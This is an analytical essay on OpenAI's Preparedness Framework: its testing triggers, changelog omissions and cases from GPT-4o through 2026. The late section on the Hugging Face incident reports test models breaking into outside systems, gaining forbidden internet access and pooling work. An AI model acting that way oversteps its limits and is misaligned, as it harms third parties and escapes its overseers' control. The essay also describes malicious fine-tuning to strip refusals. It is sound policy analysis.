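The scope rule doesn't clearly require OpenAI to re-evaluate a model when an outsider publishes a better scaffold. OpenAI hasn't made a new deployment or updated an old one, so step 1 of the procedure isn't met. The phrase "no longer reasonably applicable" belongs to the example about changes in deployment conditions, which are the same as before, though one could argue that it also describes the old Capabilities Report. Version 2 keeps the beta's fast-track process, which OpenAI can use when, for example, a change in its understanding of a model's safety calls for an urgent response. This process gets a report to the SAG sooner, but somebody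 still has to decide to write it.

The rule for safeguards is firmer. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that safeguards aren't working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A jailbreak that spreads online could start such a review without any new deployment. Because the review would concern the safeguards, OpenAI could finish it without measuring the model's capabilities again. A model below High might not have a Safeguards Report to review.

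### What OpenAI promises to publish

OpenAI promises to release information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category, its reasons for deploying the model and any other decisive factors. For models beyond High, it also promises information about safeguards. It can redact or summarise any of this information.

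OpenAI doesn't define "major", and the term doesn't match either the scope rule or the announcement's promise to publish findings with each frontier model release. Releasing an old model's weights could be a major deployment without being a frontier model release. An internal coding agent, or a modest update that turns out to be unexpectedly good at biology, could be within scope and go through the entire process without being a major deployment or a frontier model release.

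Employees can see somewhat more than the public. They may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also commits to documenting the reports sent to the SAG and the SAG's decisions and reasoning.

Neither arrangement covers a deployment that OpenAI considers out of scope. OpenAI doesn't have to publish or explain that judgement, and if nobody refers the case to the SAG, there may be no record for an employee to request. Outsiders can't tell an update that OpenAI tested without publishing the results from one it never tested.

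## What the rewrite did to coverage, according to critics and OpenAI

When OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2, it changed most of the clauses on when a model needs testing. It also added a twelve-item change log as an appendix. The table compares the two versions and shows which changes appear in the log.

| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Result | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
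| Compute trigger | Test after any more-than-twofold increase in effective compute | None | Dropped | No |
| Algorithmic trigger | Test after a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | Dropped | No |
| General duty | Test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change | Test before each covered deployment | Replaced | No |
| Tests during training | Periodic, for example on checkpoints | A suitable checkpoint, if forecasts point to severe risk | Narrowed | No |
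| Regular reports | Monthly | A Capabilities Report for each covered deployment | Dropped as a monthly duty | The new reports only |
| Fine-tuned test versions | For each kind of misuse | Where the expected access calls for them, such as a release of weights | Narrowed | Only as "more detail" on elicitation |
| Audits of test results | By independent third parties | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | Made optional | No |
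| Models derived from one below High | No exemption | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | Exemption added | No |
| Internal agents | Not named | Named, if they substantially advance capability | Added | No |
| Changes in access | Not named | Named, if the old reports no longer apply | Added | No |
| Fast track for urgent risks | Yes | Yes | Kept | Nothing to record |

Version 2 never mentions effective compute, and nobody could learn from the change log that the beta had a compute rule.

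Several of these changes follow from OpenAI's decision in Version 2 to tie its tests to deployments instead of training. The beta defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", but a model that OpenAI trained and never released still needed tests. After the change, OpenAI had to say separately what happens to models that stay inside the company.

### What the change log leaves out

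Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete, though he did not list what was missing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has since tried to measure such omissions. Zhu compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company had disclosed each important change in its own account of the revisions.

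Zhu traced 41 commitments from the beta to version 2 and found that OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated 30, strengthened 2, and left 9 without an important change. OpenAI had also added 10 new commitments. Of these 42 changes, it announced 18 clearly, named the general subject of 14 without making clear what had changed, and didn't identify the other 10.

Zhu cites the exemption for derived models as an example of a weakening that OpenAI did not announce. Another is that OpenAI replaced the beta's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with only an option to use third-party evaluators.

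The figures are inexact. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, and gives trivial and vital commitments the same weight. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether OpenAI had announced a change fully or only in part, so the count of 10 unmentioned changes is more reliable than the split between fully and partly announced ones.

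The log has a reasonable defence. OpenAI introduces its twelve items with "Key changes include", so it never claimed to list everything. It announced some changes that critics were bound to dislike, such as the removal of persuasion from the tracked risks. It also left out improvements, including the new coverage of internal agents, which counts against the idea that it was simply hiding bad news. If partly announced changes count as omissions, OpenAI omitted 57% of its changes, the lowest rate of any developer in Zhu's comparison, while Microsoft omitted 86%.

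This defence is weaker for the compute rule, which was the beta's only numerical trigger. A list of key changes to a testing policy that includes the end of yearly safety drills should also include the change to the compute rule. Zhu finds that several companies have removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds in this way. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed a "2x" from its description of how much AI research would have to speed up to cross a threshold.

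The omission from the change log may have affected reviews of version 2. In 2023, Mowshowitz praised the rule of testing at every doubling, and Stein-Perlman put it first in his summary of the beta in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Neither discusses its removal in his review of version 2. They may have noticed the removal and thought it unimportant, but a line in the change log would at least have pointed it out.

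Employees may have trouble keeping track too. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that safety work was so "siloed" that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed through. This is one anonymous account about safety procedures in general, but it suggests that a complete list of changes would be useful inside the company as well as outside.

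For most of its revisions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit. A marked-up copy of OpenAI's rewrite would have helped less, because almost every line would have been marked. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each important change and its direction. California already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A company could satisfy either requirement with a general description. It is also unclear how far these rules would apply to the next version of the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet them.

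### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote him accusing OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and also saying he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

Adler's objection was mainly about candour. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether these tests were necessary, and he thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But in either case, he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

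"Fine-tuned models" could mean models that OpenAI fine-tunes to make products, some of which version 2 exempts from further safety measures. It could also mean models that OpenAI fine-tunes only to test how dangerous they become with extra training for one kind of misuse. The beta explicitly committed OpenAI to the second kind of fine-tuning, so Adler probably meant that kind.

In version 2, OpenAI instead calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with fine-tuning if the weights will be released. The two methods can give different results. Suppose OpenAI sets its warning score at 55% on a set of hard virology questions. If a model that never refuses gives useful answers to 45% of them, and to 58% after extra training on laboratory records, only the model with extra training would set off the warning.

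Version 2's approach makes sense if OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. An attacker then can't give the model that extra training, so 45% is the better estimate of what the attacker could get from it. Testing every model as if anyone could retrain it would lead OpenAI to restrict some models unnecessarily.

The main difficulty is theft, because someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them, whatever access OpenAI intended to give. Version 2 requires OpenAI to apply its High security standard only to models that reach High. The model in the example could stay below High in OpenAI's tests and so lack the security meant to stop thieves who could fine-tune it to High or above. The beta avoided this problem by basing security on the most dangerous version of the model that testers could produce.

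The revised wording leaves OpenAI room to deal with this. Its tests should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract, and that adversary could be a thief. The framework also gives releasing the weights only as an example of when to fine-tune. But OpenAI would have to choose to extend the tests this way, whereas in the beta it had promised to run such tests.

Narrowing the promise may have changed little in practice. Stein-Perlman claims in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions. If he is right, version 2 mostly dropped tests that OpenAI wasn't running. The company has run the kind of test that version 2 kept. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it tested what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning the model, and METR (2025) reviewed its methods.

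OpenAI's two replies to reporters don't settle Adler's complaint, because neither explains why the company gave up its broader promise on fine-tuned test versions. When CyberScoop asked about a model released without a safety report, a spokesperson pointed to the new scope rule. When Obsolete asked about a report that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, a spokesperson again pointed to the updated framework and described the company's safety practices as "really rigorous".

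Stein-Perlman says OpenAI also ignored the beta's promise of independent audits, and he calls the optional outside evaluation in version 2 "weaker but more honest". METR did test o1, but testing a model is different from checking whether OpenAI's own results are sound.

The more honest wording makes OpenAI harder to hold to account, even if Stein-Perlman is right to prefer it. Critics could point to the beta and ask where the audits were. Under version 2, OpenAI can skip outside testing without breaking its word if it decides that a deployment doesn't warrant it.

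### Deciding what to test before testing it

The scope rule is also partly circular. OpenAI has to test a deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous threshold, but testing provides the best evidence of whether it might.

Version 2 has a gap because it does not require even a quick test for deciding whether a deployment is covered. The automated evaluations are mandatory only once a deployment is covered. Using a quick test to decide whether more testing is needed is sensible and is not circular, even though the evidence is incomplete. Doctors do this when they use a blood test to decide who needs a biopsy.

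Any mistakes at this stage add to mistakes in the tests themselves. Suppose 10 of OpenAI's updates in some period really do take a model over a threshold. OpenAI correctly suspects 8 of them, and its evaluations detect 90% of the dangerous models they are used on:

10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2

On average, OpenAI would miss 2.8 of the 10, including 2 that it never tested. Even a perfect test would find only the other 8.

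A second trigger that doesn't depend on the same judgement can catch some of the updates that judgement misses. If a compute rule required tests for one of the two updates that OpenAI failed to suspect, OpenAI would evaluate 9 and detect 8.1 on average. The rule would help less if most dangerous updates involved little extra training, as they might with reasoning models, because it would miss those too.

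The beta's general duty to catch capability changes was circular in the same way, but the beta also had a compute trigger, which OpenAI removed in the rewrite. That trigger didn't require anyone to guess how capable a model was, although someone still had to estimate its training efficiency.

Version 2 partly replaces that protection by covering every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. The circularity matters most for minor updates, distilled models and models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI could remove much of the problem by promising to run its automated tests on all three. It designed those tests for frequent releases, so the extra work should be manageable.

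### Who decides what is "significant"?

OpenAI uses the word "significant" five times in the scope rule and its footnote, to describe agents, changes in deployment conditions, new features and gains in capability, without giving a number for any of them. Whether a gain is "unexpectedly" significant also depends on what OpenAI expected, which outsiders usually don't know.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. Her complaint was about publication, but which models OpenAI must test also depends partly on what counts as "frontier".

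OpenAI has not used the word "frontier" consistently. Its list of frontier releases included the small o3-mini, but its spokesperson referred CyberScoop to a 2023 post about focusing safety testing on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores frameworks partly on whether the company states how often it will evaluate its models, in terms of effective compute or time. One framework received 0% on this criterion because its developer said only that it typically repeated evaluations as a model neared or completed training. OpenAI's beta set a compute interval, but version 2 sets neither a compute interval nor a time interval.

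OpenAI can fairly answer that the beta was vague too. It never defined a "non-trivial" capability change or a "major" breakthrough, and even its only numerical threshold depended on an uncertain estimate of efficiency. Broad wording can also cover unforeseen developments. A rule about significant new features applies to features that didn't exist in 2025, whereas a list of specific ones would need constant updating. The SAG settles unclear cases, so the team that wants to release a model doesn't make the final decision on whether it needs testing.

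But the beta's vague duty came with a specific compute rule, which counts as a fixed minimum under Zhu's coding rules. Those rules treat everything named in a list introduced by "including" as guaranteed, and a list introduced by "for example" as only illustrating a more general rule. By that standard, the cases in version 2 are only examples. One of them, "every frontier model" for external release, is still fairly firm because of the word "every", but the others mostly depend on OpenAI's judgement.

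Mowshowitz calls version 2 a "trust us" document for reasons like this. He thinks its procedures offer little protection if OpenAI doesn't follow their spirit. Someone who trusts OpenAI might reasonably prefer a flexible rule to a crude number, but someone who doesn't will want at least one condition that the company can't avoid through interpretation.

### Does version 2 guarantee any test at all?

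Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further than the critics who object to particular words. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, they argue that version 2 doesn't guarantee even the tests it describes most clearly.

Their method comes from affordance theory, which usually deals with physical objects and software. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or encourages. A speed bump encourages drivers to slow down, while a locked gate stops them. The researchers sorted passages of version 2 by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. Only a demand or a refusal is impossible to work around.

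The researchers asked what each passage means for OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They found that OpenAI requests evaluations in its three tracked categories but demands none. In their view, the CEO can bypass an evaluation because the leadership has power over the SAG and the resources for testing. The board may object afterwards, but the researchers classify its oversight as another request because nothing ensures that it will act.

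The word "requires" is misleading because it makes a company policy sound like a law. If the CEO decided to release a model without testing it, nobody outside the board could use the Preparedness Framework to stop the release. Mowshowitz reaches much the same conclusion, though he credits OpenAI for being open about how little the document binds it.

However, the researchers set a standard that almost no voluntary policy could meet. They argue partly that version 2 is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that would be equally true of a much stricter document. A broken commitment can still have consequences, because employees can report it, journalists can write about it, and the board can reverse a decision. The researchers also describe the CEO as a current co-leader of the Safety and Security Committee, citing its May 2024 membership, but OpenAI had already made the committee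 independent that September.

Their argument is also of little use for judging what changed in 2025, because they analysed only version 2, and the beta contained the same clause allowing the leadership to act without the SAG. By their standard, OpenAI's compute rule was probably a request too, so when OpenAI removed it, critics lost something they could hold the company to, but not a guarantee.

The researchers also compared version 2 with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT and found that OpenAI prioritises evaluation for only some of the risks in 3 of them. The comparison overstates the gap, because the list includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which hardly belong in a policy about sudden catastrophes, and because OpenAI tests for some other problems, such as bias and hallucinations, outside the framework.

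The removal of the persuasion category is a better example of reduced coverage, because OpenAI used to test for persuasion under the same policy. OpenAI now relies on usage rules and monitoring for misuse after release. Mowshowitz objects that people under the influence of a highly persuasive model might not want to stop it, so the harm could be hard to reverse. Stein-Perlman thinks OpenAI was right to drop the category. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn also found the change reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and usage rules can address it.

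Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI dropped the "unknown unknowns" category. OpenAI can still add a danger to the framework once it has identified one, but he thinks the point of the category was to take unidentified dangers seriously. Stein-Perlman replies that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Dropping it probably has little effect on repeat testing, because nobody can design a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

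### What the new rule does better

Stein-Perlman is cautiously favourable about the rewrite overall. He finds that OpenAI thinks more clearly about how evaluations and safeguards fit together, and he considers the structure more sensible. He also welcomes the wide scope of testing, which covers internal agents.

He is especially pleased that version 2 deals with misalignment during internal use. The beta had only one sentence on the alignment of a model with Critical abilities, and it did not explain how OpenAI would check that alignment. An agent that works on OpenAI's own code could do harm before any customer has access to it, so a rule that applied only to public releases would require testing too late or not at all.

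The gain in testing is smaller than the gain in safeguards, though. If OpenAI trained an internal model with three times the effective compute of the last one it had tested, the beta's compute rule would have required testing even if the model wasn't an agent. Version 2 would require it only if OpenAI considered the model likely enough to reach a threshold or pose a severe risk. Without the clause on internal agents, the move from triggers based on training to triggers based on deployment would have left an even larger gap.

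OpenAI's revision explicitly covers changes in access, which the beta's triggers did not clearly cover because such changes need no further training by OpenAI. Mowshowitz likes the principle that a test result should apply only under the conditions assumed in the test, and he suggests that OpenAI state these conditions with each result. For example, OpenAI might say that a model is safe to release if customers can't fine-tune it, and then test the model again if it wants to allow fine-tuning.

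This clause results partly from the narrower approach to fine-tuning. Under the beta, OpenAI was supposed to test the most dangerous version of a model from the start, so letting customers fine-tune it later should not have changed the results much. Under version 2, OpenAI tests for the access it expects people to have, so it must re-evaluate the model when that access changes. This can save unnecessary work on models that remain tightly controlled, but it is safe only if OpenAI recognises when its old assumptions no longer apply, and the company makes that judgement itself.

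Even Stein-Perlman prefers the beta's treatment of forecasts, which have a much smaller role in version 2. He would also like a safety buffer for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. He thinks a buffer would be better than rushing to complete every evaluation before release, which he says OpenAI has done. A company with a large enough buffer could safely finish some tests after release.

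## How the rules worked on actual OpenAI models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI publishes test results release by release and almost never names the clause that prompted a test. To judge how the triggers worked, one has to identify what changed in each model, work out which trigger should have applied, and compare that with what OpenAI tested and when. Evidence is scarcest for a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

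### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply the beta framework was GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. The model handled text, images and sound in a single network, which was clearly a non-trivial change in capability. The general duty to test therefore applied, regardless of the compute figures.

Testers had one week, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. Staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. A member of the Preparedness team confirmed the one-week period and said it was enough time to complete the tests, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

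He also said the team had prepared extensively. It held dry runs in the weeks before, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to study the results. In April, OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

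The fallback plan means that the team tested one version of GPT-4o and then treated the final version as different enough to need testing again, which is how the beta was supposed to work. The plan also gave OpenAI a way to meet its launch date without releasing an untested model, at least if its leaders would have switched to the earlier version.

OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the beta's schedule, which set no minimum time for a test, but a week may well not have been enough to find the "worst known case". OpenAI's published account of the tests doesn't appear to mention the versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse that the beta required, and training and testing several of them in a week would have been hard. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, but OpenAI also committed to allowing more time in future.

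OpenAI published the system card and scorecard on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. It gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to snapshots of the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI had held back some features in May, and the last phase of red-teaming was about the voice mode, so the company tested this new way of using the model before most people had access to it. The beta framework didn't name such a change as a trigger.

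### From months to days

OpenAI also tested some models quickly after GPT-4o. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved, and called the short time "reckless".

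OpenAI published version 2 four days after Semafor's summary and again set no minimum testing time. It could therefore give its testers a single afternoon and comply with either version, as long as the required tests took place.

Less time doesn't always make tests worse, because automated evaluations can finish in hours and a team that has tested five similar models should be faster with the sixth. But people also need time to notice when a result is wrong. METR had to adapt its scaffolding before it could see o1's real ability, and a team with only three days might well have stopped at the first scores.

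The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the two were basically identical.

### o1: close to final

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, twelve weeks after a preview version. The company ran the Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint. Further post-training then made the model better at following instructions and formats, and OpenAI decided that its earlier results still applied. It ran some other safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, on the released version.

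The extra training was far too small to double effective compute, and nobody has suggested that it involved a major breakthrough. The only remaining trigger was the general duty to catch any non-trivial change. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that improving a model's formatting doesn't increase its knowledge of virology.

The argument is weaker for hacking. OpenAI had blamed o1's low hacking scores largely on poor instruction-following, which the extra training improved, so it had a specific reason to expect a better score. It could have checked easily by rerunning the automated hacking tests. The beta also called for tests "after training", which doesn't describe tests on a checkpoint that will be trained further.

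The mistake was probably harmless. The tested version scored 13% on university-level hacking challenges, and even twice that would have left the model well short of the High threshold. But OpenAI based its decision on the update's purpose, which would be a poor habit with a model close to a threshold.

### Deep research: 23 days without a card

OpenAI released deep research to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan on 2 February 2025. It published no Preparedness results for the system until 25 February, 23 days later, when it released the system card and extended access to cheaper plans.

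OpenAI says in the card that it completed the Preparedness evaluations before the first launch. If so, it delayed only publication, which the beta didn't explicitly require.

The system was an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for browsing the web. Both the training and the new tools could have changed its capabilities. The beta's general duty covered the change in capability, but nothing in the text covered the jump in users three weeks later. Wider access didn't alter the model, but it let many more people look for ways around its safeguards. Outsiders couldn't read about the tests until the day access widened.

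### The missing compute figure

No OpenAI system card from the beta period appears to report an effective-compute figure or describe a test as triggered by a more-than-twofold increase in it. The compute rule was in force for almost 16 months with no public example of its use.

The first version of the GPT-4.5 system card, released on 27 February 2025, comes closest to giving a figure for the growth in effective compute. In it, OpenAI described the model as its largest, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". If this means that GPT-4.5 needed less than a tenth of the compute to match GPT-4, effective compute would have risen more than tenfold, or at least three doublings, even for a training run of the same size. But OpenAI didn't explain how it measured efficiency, and the phrase could mean something else.

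In the same card, OpenAI reports running automated Preparedness evaluations throughout training, on early post-trained checkpoints and on the launched model. This schedule may well have satisfied the compute rule without OpenAI saying so, or it may have let compute more than double between two evaluations. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't disclose the compute used at each checkpoint.

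This makes the critics' loss in 2025 much smaller. A numerical trigger is easier for outsiders to enforce than a vague one only if they can see the number. The public could never have used the trigger to insist on a test, though OpenAI's own staff perhaps could have, which would have been useful.

GPT-4.5 also shows how loosely OpenAI used the word "frontier". The first version of its system card called it "not a frontier model", a statement that OpenAI soon removed. Less than two months later, OpenAI listed GPT-4.5 among its frontier model releases when announcing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

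### GPT-4.1 arrived a day early

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Version 2 of the framework is dated 15 April, so the beta still applied at launch.

Only the shorter summary of the beta on OpenAI's website limited testing to frontier models. The standard in the full text is whether there has been a non-trivial change in capability, and whether GPT-4.1 met it depends on which models it is compared with. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as 21 percentage points better than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but it was unremarkable next to the company's reasoning models.

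The general duty therefore required new tests of GPT-4.1 when it was compared with GPT-4o. But there was little reason to expect a new danger when it was compared with the most capable models OpenAI had already tested. Comparing it with those models is more useful for safety, unless GPT-4.1 was better than them at something specific, such as handling very long documents.

OpenAI could have run the tests and kept the results to itself, as the beta allowed, so the missing card doesn't prove that it skipped them. The objection to the release is that nobody outside the company could find out whether it had run the tests.

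On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, a step that did fall under version 2. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card. This is a much better reason than the label "not frontier". Since o3 was below High in every category, a weaker model was unlikely to reach that level, and version 2 wouldn't have required new tests.

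### ChatGPT agent: new tools, new level

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and published its system card the same day. The agent combined deep research's ability to carry out long investigations with a browser in which it could click and type, a command line, and access to users' other apps. OpenAI built it from the same family of models as o3.

Version 2 covered this release because it was a new frontier system for external use. Its tools would probably also have counted as significant new features, even if OpenAI had added them to a model it already offered. The beta would have required tests too, but only because of the change in capability.

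Unlike o3, ChatGPT agent was treated by OpenAI as High in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI switched on the corresponding safeguards. It said it was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The difference could come from the system's tools, its additional training compared with o3, or what OpenAI's testers had learned between April and July. OpenAI's precaution matters too, since a company can change a model's level by becoming more cautious about the same evidence. Whatever the cause, a new test was clearly worth running, because someone who relied on o3's results for this system would have missed the need for safeguards.

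### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it had to plan for attackers who could retrain them. In line with version 2, it therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as part of its tests.

The researchers first tested the ordinary version, which didn't reach High in any category. They then gave the model an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, so that it stopped refusing. Next, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

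Even after this training, the model did worse than o3 on the tests of catastrophic risk, and o3 was below High. The researchers also compared it with other developers' open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models, without special training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but wouldn't substantially advance them.

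OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and had far more skill and compute than most attackers, so its test result is probably close to what a well-equipped group could have achieved that summer. The test also comes closer than any other published one to what the beta had promised for every model.

Its main limit is that people can keep retraining gpt-oss for years with methods nobody had in August 2025, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights. A later test could show that OpenAI had underestimated the model, but by then OpenAI could do little except warn people. The comparison with o3 also depends on the tests of o3 being right. If those tests missed an ability that both models had, finding gpt-oss slightly weaker than o3 would not show that gpt-oss was safe.

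A release of weights therefore needs a larger safety margin than other deployments, but OpenAI doesn't set one in version 2.

### An argument about High in cybersecurity

By 2026, the disputes had moved from whether OpenAI had tested a model to what it had to do about the results. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first to reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment that version 2 requires for large-scale internal use at this level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

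OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate on its own over long periods (long-range autonomy), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

Version 2 offers some support for each side. OpenAI writes, in its description of the risk from a model at High, that long-range autonomy combined with hacking skill could let the model escape its controls. The list of required safeguards next to that description does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is more natural, since a company that wants a requirement to be conditional would normally put the condition in the requirement.

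Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would depend on whether a model has long-range autonomy. This is a research category, and version 2 does not require tests for it before each covered deployment. A model could therefore gain the ability in an update, and the earlier conclusion that the safeguards weren't needed would stand until someone happened to check.

### The internal model in the Hugging Face incident

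In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The questions here are whether version 2 covered the model mainly responsible and what OpenAI had learned about that model beforehand.

OpenAI first called that model a "pre-release model" that was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as an "internal-only research model", one of several that the company had begun training in May and June and did not intend to release. OpenAI now calls it Internal Model 1.

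Version 2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, so a true pre-release model would have been in scope. A model that was never going to be released would be covered only if the example about internal agents or the clause about models in development applied to it.

The internal-agent example fits most of the facts. Internal Model 1 could work through long tasks with tools, and if it was more capable than the company's newest public model, it was probably a substantial advance. But the example illustrates a rule about deployments, and OpenAI's account mentions the model only in training and evaluation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that it was "internally deployed". OpenAI seems to use "deployed" more narrowly, since it describes internal deployments and training runs as separate kinds of work.

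Under the narrower meaning, the example would have covered Internal Model 1 only once OpenAI's staff began using it for their own work. That reading of the text is defensible, but it covers the model too late, because a model with tools and internet access can also do damage during testing.

The better argument that version 2 covered the model rests on the development clause, which depends on a forecast of severe risk. OpenAI had already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity, so a more capable successor was an obvious candidate for such a forecast. OpenAI hasn't said whether it made one. Version 2 covered the model if it did; otherwise the clause imposed no duty, and OpenAI's failure was not forecasting the risk.

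A compute trigger might not have helped. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models used similar amounts of training compute, only the efficiency factor could have produced a doubling, and OpenAI would have had to estimate that factor correctly for a research model it had just trained. The increase might have been large enough if OpenAI had measured it from an older model. The beta's periodic tests during training would have been more reliable here than its twofold rule.

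### What OpenAI knew about the model

OpenAI was still evaluating the model when the incident occurred. It says it runs such evaluations to understand what its models can do and to choose safeguards for deployment. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI gives no Preparedness level for Internal Model 1 and mentions no earlier Capabilities Report or SAG decision. There may have been one that OpenAI hasn't published. After the incident, it promised a review with the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

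The incident exposes a problem that neither version of the framework addressed. Under both, OpenAI tests a model first and then chooses protections based on the results, so a new model goes through its most provocative tests before anyone has decided how closely to guard it. The models in the incident also had reduced refusals, which suits a capability test but means the tested version may be more dangerous than the one OpenAI would release.

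OpenAI's follow-up supports this. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions, protections that were absent in July.

A simple rule would have reduced the gap. If a new model looks at least as capable as one already at High, the developer could treat it as High, or one level above, until the tests are finished. OpenAI's commitment in version 2 to start work on safeguards early is similar, but it doesn't require the safeguards to be in place, and it applies only to systems already in scope.

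Some of the trouble came from how OpenAI applied the framework rather than from its text. An internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how far the behaviour had spread. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. The framework's fast-track process seems to fit this case, but OpenAI has not said that anybody used it.

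The incident also raises doubts about what a capability test should measure. OpenAI found that agents with separate tasks had pooled their work, which let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. The thresholds in version 2 refer to "a model". If testers run and score each agent alone, they may correctly find that no single agent reaches Critical, even though several hundred copies of the same model working together would.

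### Had it already reached Critical?

Several critics thought the incident showed that OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold without acknowledging it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that a plain reading of the definition "would say yes". Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would have Critical safeguards before continuing. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

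OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it was designating at Critical, so it hadn't given Internal Model 1 that label.

Johnson acknowledged that OpenAI could defend this. The definition requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the July incident may not have included the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

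The defence works for only half of the definition of Critical. A model can also reach Critical if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new strategy against a hardened target, regardless of how severe each flaw is. OpenAI would have to argue that the target wasn't hardened, that the strategy wasn't new, or that the agents were given more than a general goal. It might be right on one of these points, but it hasn't published the argument.

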